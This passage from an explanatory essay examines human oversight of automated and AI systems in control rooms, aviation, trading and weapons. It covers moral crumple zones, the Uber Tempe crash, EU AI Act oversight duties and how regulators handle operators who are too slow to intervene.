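Gan and Gan suggest testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI on the same new cases. They score each arrangement with *d*′, a standard index that rises with the share of errors caught and falls with the rate of false alarms, so rejecting everything does not earn a high score. In their model, if people and the AI contribute independent evidence and use it fully, the square of the team's score equals the sum of the squares of their separate scores.

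In one example, the squared scores are 2.71 for people and 6.25 for the AI, so the team should reach 8.96. A team that scored 7 would beat the AI but fall short of 8.96, perhaps because its operators defer too much to the AI or rely on the same evidence. If the team scored less than 6.25, the AI would do better alone.

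## Who is accountable for the outcome, and what do the rules require?

When something goes wrong, "who was responsible?" can mean four different things:

- Who had the authority to decide?
- Who could in practice have intervened?
- Who must explain what happened?
- Who pays, or is punished?

In a control room, responsibility is often divided among different people. It is unclear from recordings of Spain's grid operators before the blackout whether they believed they had the authority to start extra power plants outside the market's price ranking. In SMART's chain of review, facility managers decide whether to use the software's advice, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. An organisation can also make an operator responsible on paper without giving them enough time or information to intervene.

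### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this last problem. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began, but chose not to stop the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily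 on human error.

Certification can also shift blame to the pilot. Elish argues that an autopilot officially works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under that standard, if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the cause. Elish selected only a handful of cases, which cannot show how often this happens, and writes about public blame rather than legal liability.

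### The Uber crash in Arizona

Elish also discusses a crash whose legal consequences were still undecided in 2019. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

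The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, published in November 2019, found that the car's software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the encounter. The safety driver had repeatedly looked down at her phone.

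| | Safety driver | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | To brake or steer at any time | Over the software, staffing and driver supervision |
| Chance to intervene | A few seconds, if she had been watching | Months before the trip |
| Duty to explain | To police and federal investigators | To police and federal investigators |
| Consequences | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' probation | Settled with the victim's family; no criminal charges |

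The case only partly supports Elish's idea of a crumple zone. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and judged that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. She therefore had more control than Elish's idea suggests.

People predictably lose attention when they watch a machine that rarely needs help. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one and rarely checked recordings of its drivers. The investigators listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing causes. Uber had more time and more ways to prevent the death than the driver did, but only the driver was criminally convicted.

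### The case for a named person in charge

Someone should be personally in charge. US aviation rules, with good reason, make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the final authority on its operation.

In an emergency, someone must be able to act without negotiating. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disconnected. For part of the descent, according to Elish, one pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled his back, and neither knew what the other was doing. All 228 people on board died. Clearer authority might have helped, but the crew also misunderstood the situation, and the controls gave them no sense of each other's actions.

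Naming an accountable person also prevents what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a failure that each can blame someone else. An operator whose licence is at stake has a strong reason to refuse unsafe work.

These arguments are convincing if the named person has the means to do the job. They also apply to more than one person. An operator can answer for ignoring a clear alarm, while a named executive answers for the number of alarms and staff and the limits on what the AI may do. After the Tempe crash, such a rule would have drawn attention to the decision to leave one person alone in the car.

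### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its main oversight duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the provider's duties. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

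- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately.

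The requirement for authority and support is the law's best protection against a moral crumple zone. A company would plainly break this requirement if it made an analyst responsible for an AI but forbade them to switch it off. It is less clear whether overloading the analyst would also break it, because the Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee and no minimum time for each. A regulator or court would have to decide whether "support" includes enough colleagues to keep up with the work.

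The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because in experiments by Skitka and colleagues, learning about the bias only partly protected people from it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. The Act does not require a second person's confirmation in a grid control room, where getting it would often take too long.

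### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law's reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, is that a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale.

Much of the work described in the earlier sections falls under other rules. Aviation and railways have their own safety laws, and the Act does not cover military AI. An AI that monitors patients can count as high-risk as part of a medical device.

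In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on where the boundary lies. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage and leaves the response to the operator | No |
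| Forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, under a person's supervision | No |
| Watches a grid's communication networks for cyberattacks | No |

The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls this a narrow gateway. Its boundary is also unclear, since the first and third systems both look for anomalies and leave decisions to people, yet only the first counts as high-risk. The Commission explains that the outage warning is one precaution among several and not essential for safe operation, and that a false warning would not itself cause an outage.

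That overlooks the opposite error, in which no warning comes, as happened in Ohio in 2003. The alarm software there did not use AI, but an AI system doing the same job might well fall outside the high-risk category because a person makes the final decision. The duty to make human oversight effective would not apply then, even though safety depended on the operator noticing that the warnings had stopped.

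The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how responsibility can move from one company to another. A general-purpose system may count as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any use without consistently excluding high-risk ones. If a grid company gives a high-risk purpose, such as deciding when to shut down a line, to a system that was not previously high-risk, the company legally becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

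### Why the duties start later

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The reason given was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published only one standard, on quality management.

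If a provider lawfully puts a model of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, these duties apply to that model only if its design later changes significantly. For example, a private electricity company could buy a grid system in 2029 and have none of them, provided the first unit of that model went on sale in November 2027 and the design had not changed since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

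The same regulation softened a duty that already applied to AI of every kind. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Under a separate requirement, high-risk systems must still have competent and trained overseers.

### Aviation and financial trading

EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, classifies AI by how much it does and how much authority the person keeps:

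| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Supplies information or supports a decision | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3: advanced automation | Decides and acts with the person remote or absent | Limited or none |

EASA calls Level 2 AI "human-AI teaming". The digital air traffic controller that DLR is developing would probably be Level 2, because it instructs some flights itself. A tool that only suggests routes would be Level 1.

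These levels are not yet binding, and existing licensing and safety rules continue to apply. In November 2025, EASA proposed guidance for Levels 1 and 2 that covers AI reliability, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would write this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) adds that EASA wants to allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. EASA has also begun to explore guidance for Level 3.

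The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. This requirement does not cover Article 26, so the training, authority and support of the people who oversee AI in aviation will depend on the aviation rules.

Financial regulators have more experience with machines that act faster than people. EU Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time whenever they are sending orders to the market. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk-control function independent of the trader must do this monitoring. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also have a kill function, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. Risk and compliance staff need enough knowledge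 to follow up the alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders.

The main US rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, relies more on automatic controls. It requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be errors. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, but the rule does not explicitly require a kill function or continuous human monitoring. Under separate industry rules, the people mainly responsible for designing or supervising trading algorithms must pass an exam and register.

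The US rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. In Knight Capital's case, the regulator found the certificate itself inadequate.

### Weapons and industrial control systems

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

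People can exercise this judgement when they decide where, when and against what to use the weapon, so they do not have to approve every shot. The system must keep to the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Operators need training in what the system can and cannot do, a display they can easily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

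Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use in the field. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon remain responsible for using it with care and within the law of war.

The most specific document for industrial control systems is non-binding guidance. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and power lines. The agencies hold that people remain responsible for safety, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. They say operators should be able to check the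 AI's output against other evidence, bypass the AI and run the plant without it. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills needed to run the plant themselves.

### Records and compensation

An operator who has to explain a decision needs a record of what the AI displayed and when. Without one, investigators may know what the operator did but not what information the operator had.

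| Rules | What to record | Evidence that oversight works |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The design must allow effective oversight; no test of how many errors people catch |
| EASA guidance | Enough data to explain the AI's behaviour afterwards | Human-factors guidance, not yet binding |
| EU trading rules | Orders, for five years | Yearly self-assessment, with stress tests at twice the recent peak volume |
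| US trading rule | Controls and reviews, for at least three years | Yearly review and the chief executive's certificate |
| US weapons directive | Traceable design and testing; no fixed period for operating logs | Realistic tests before use in the field |
| Joint guidance on operational technology | Logging recommended, with no fixed period | Testing and monitoring recommended |

The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A deployer that kept them for only six months could easily lose the evidence of a fault that takes longer to discover. Under that policy, the logs of the first Therac-25 overdose would have been gone more than a year before the accidents became public.

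Automatic logs may also leave out which alert was on the operator's screen, what else the operator was handling and how long they had to respond. An investigator needs these details to judge whether the operator had a real chance to intervene. A log that records only "approved by operator" would make a moral crumple zone more likely, where the operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

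Fines under the AI Act fall mainly on organisations. A company that breaches its duties as a deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The fines do not compensate victims, but people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, without proving negligence. The directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so.

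Victims generally have three years to bring a claim after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. That gives manufacturers and deployers a reason to keep logs for much longer than six months. But if an operator misuses a system that works properly, the claim depends on each country's ordinary negligence law, under which the operator or their employer may again be liable.

### Can a required human be too slow to matter?

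A common objection to all these rules is that the person they require may be unable to do anything useful. At the rate Knight Capital lost money, an alert that took the full five seconds would arrive after the firm had lost more than $800,000. An analyst with thousands of alerts a day faces a similar problem, because he or she has only a few seconds for each one.

Regulators take three main approaches. Trading rules require automatic limits that block the fastest errors before they reach the market, and a simple way for people to stop whatever gets through. Under the weapons directive, people exercise much of their judgement before the emergency, when they set the area, the duration and the permitted targets. The AI Act is more general. It requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and allows the provider to build safeguards into the system as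 well as relying on the deployer's staff.

The approach used in trading is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on a person reacting within seconds. The weapons directive's approach is reasonable where people can foresee the situation, but a limit set in advance may be wrong for an attack nobody imagined. The AI Act's wording is flexible enough to permit either approach, but it also lets a company appoint an overloaded reviewer and claim the arrangement is proportionate.

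Engineers and managers who choose the AI's limits in advance should be accountable for those limits. When the AI acts within them, the operator on duty has decided very little. It would be unfair to blame the operator for a bad limit, though the operator may still be to blame for ignoring a clear signal to stop.

A stronger rule would require evidence about the people as well as the machine. The stress tests for trading firms check that systems can handle twice the recent peak in traffic, but they do not measure how well staff cope. The weapons directive comes closest to requiring such evidence, because US operational tests put typical military users in realistic conditions. None of the six sets of rules requires an organisation to measure how many AI errors its operators catch, or to compare the team's performance with that of the AI alone.

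US reactor operators take annual tests, and airport screeners are tested with planted images. A regulator could similarly require a control room to state how long its operators have to intervene and to show, using planted errors, how often they succeed in that time. If they rarely succeeded, the organisation could no longer present them as the safeguard and would have to add staff, slow the system down or rely on automatic limits.
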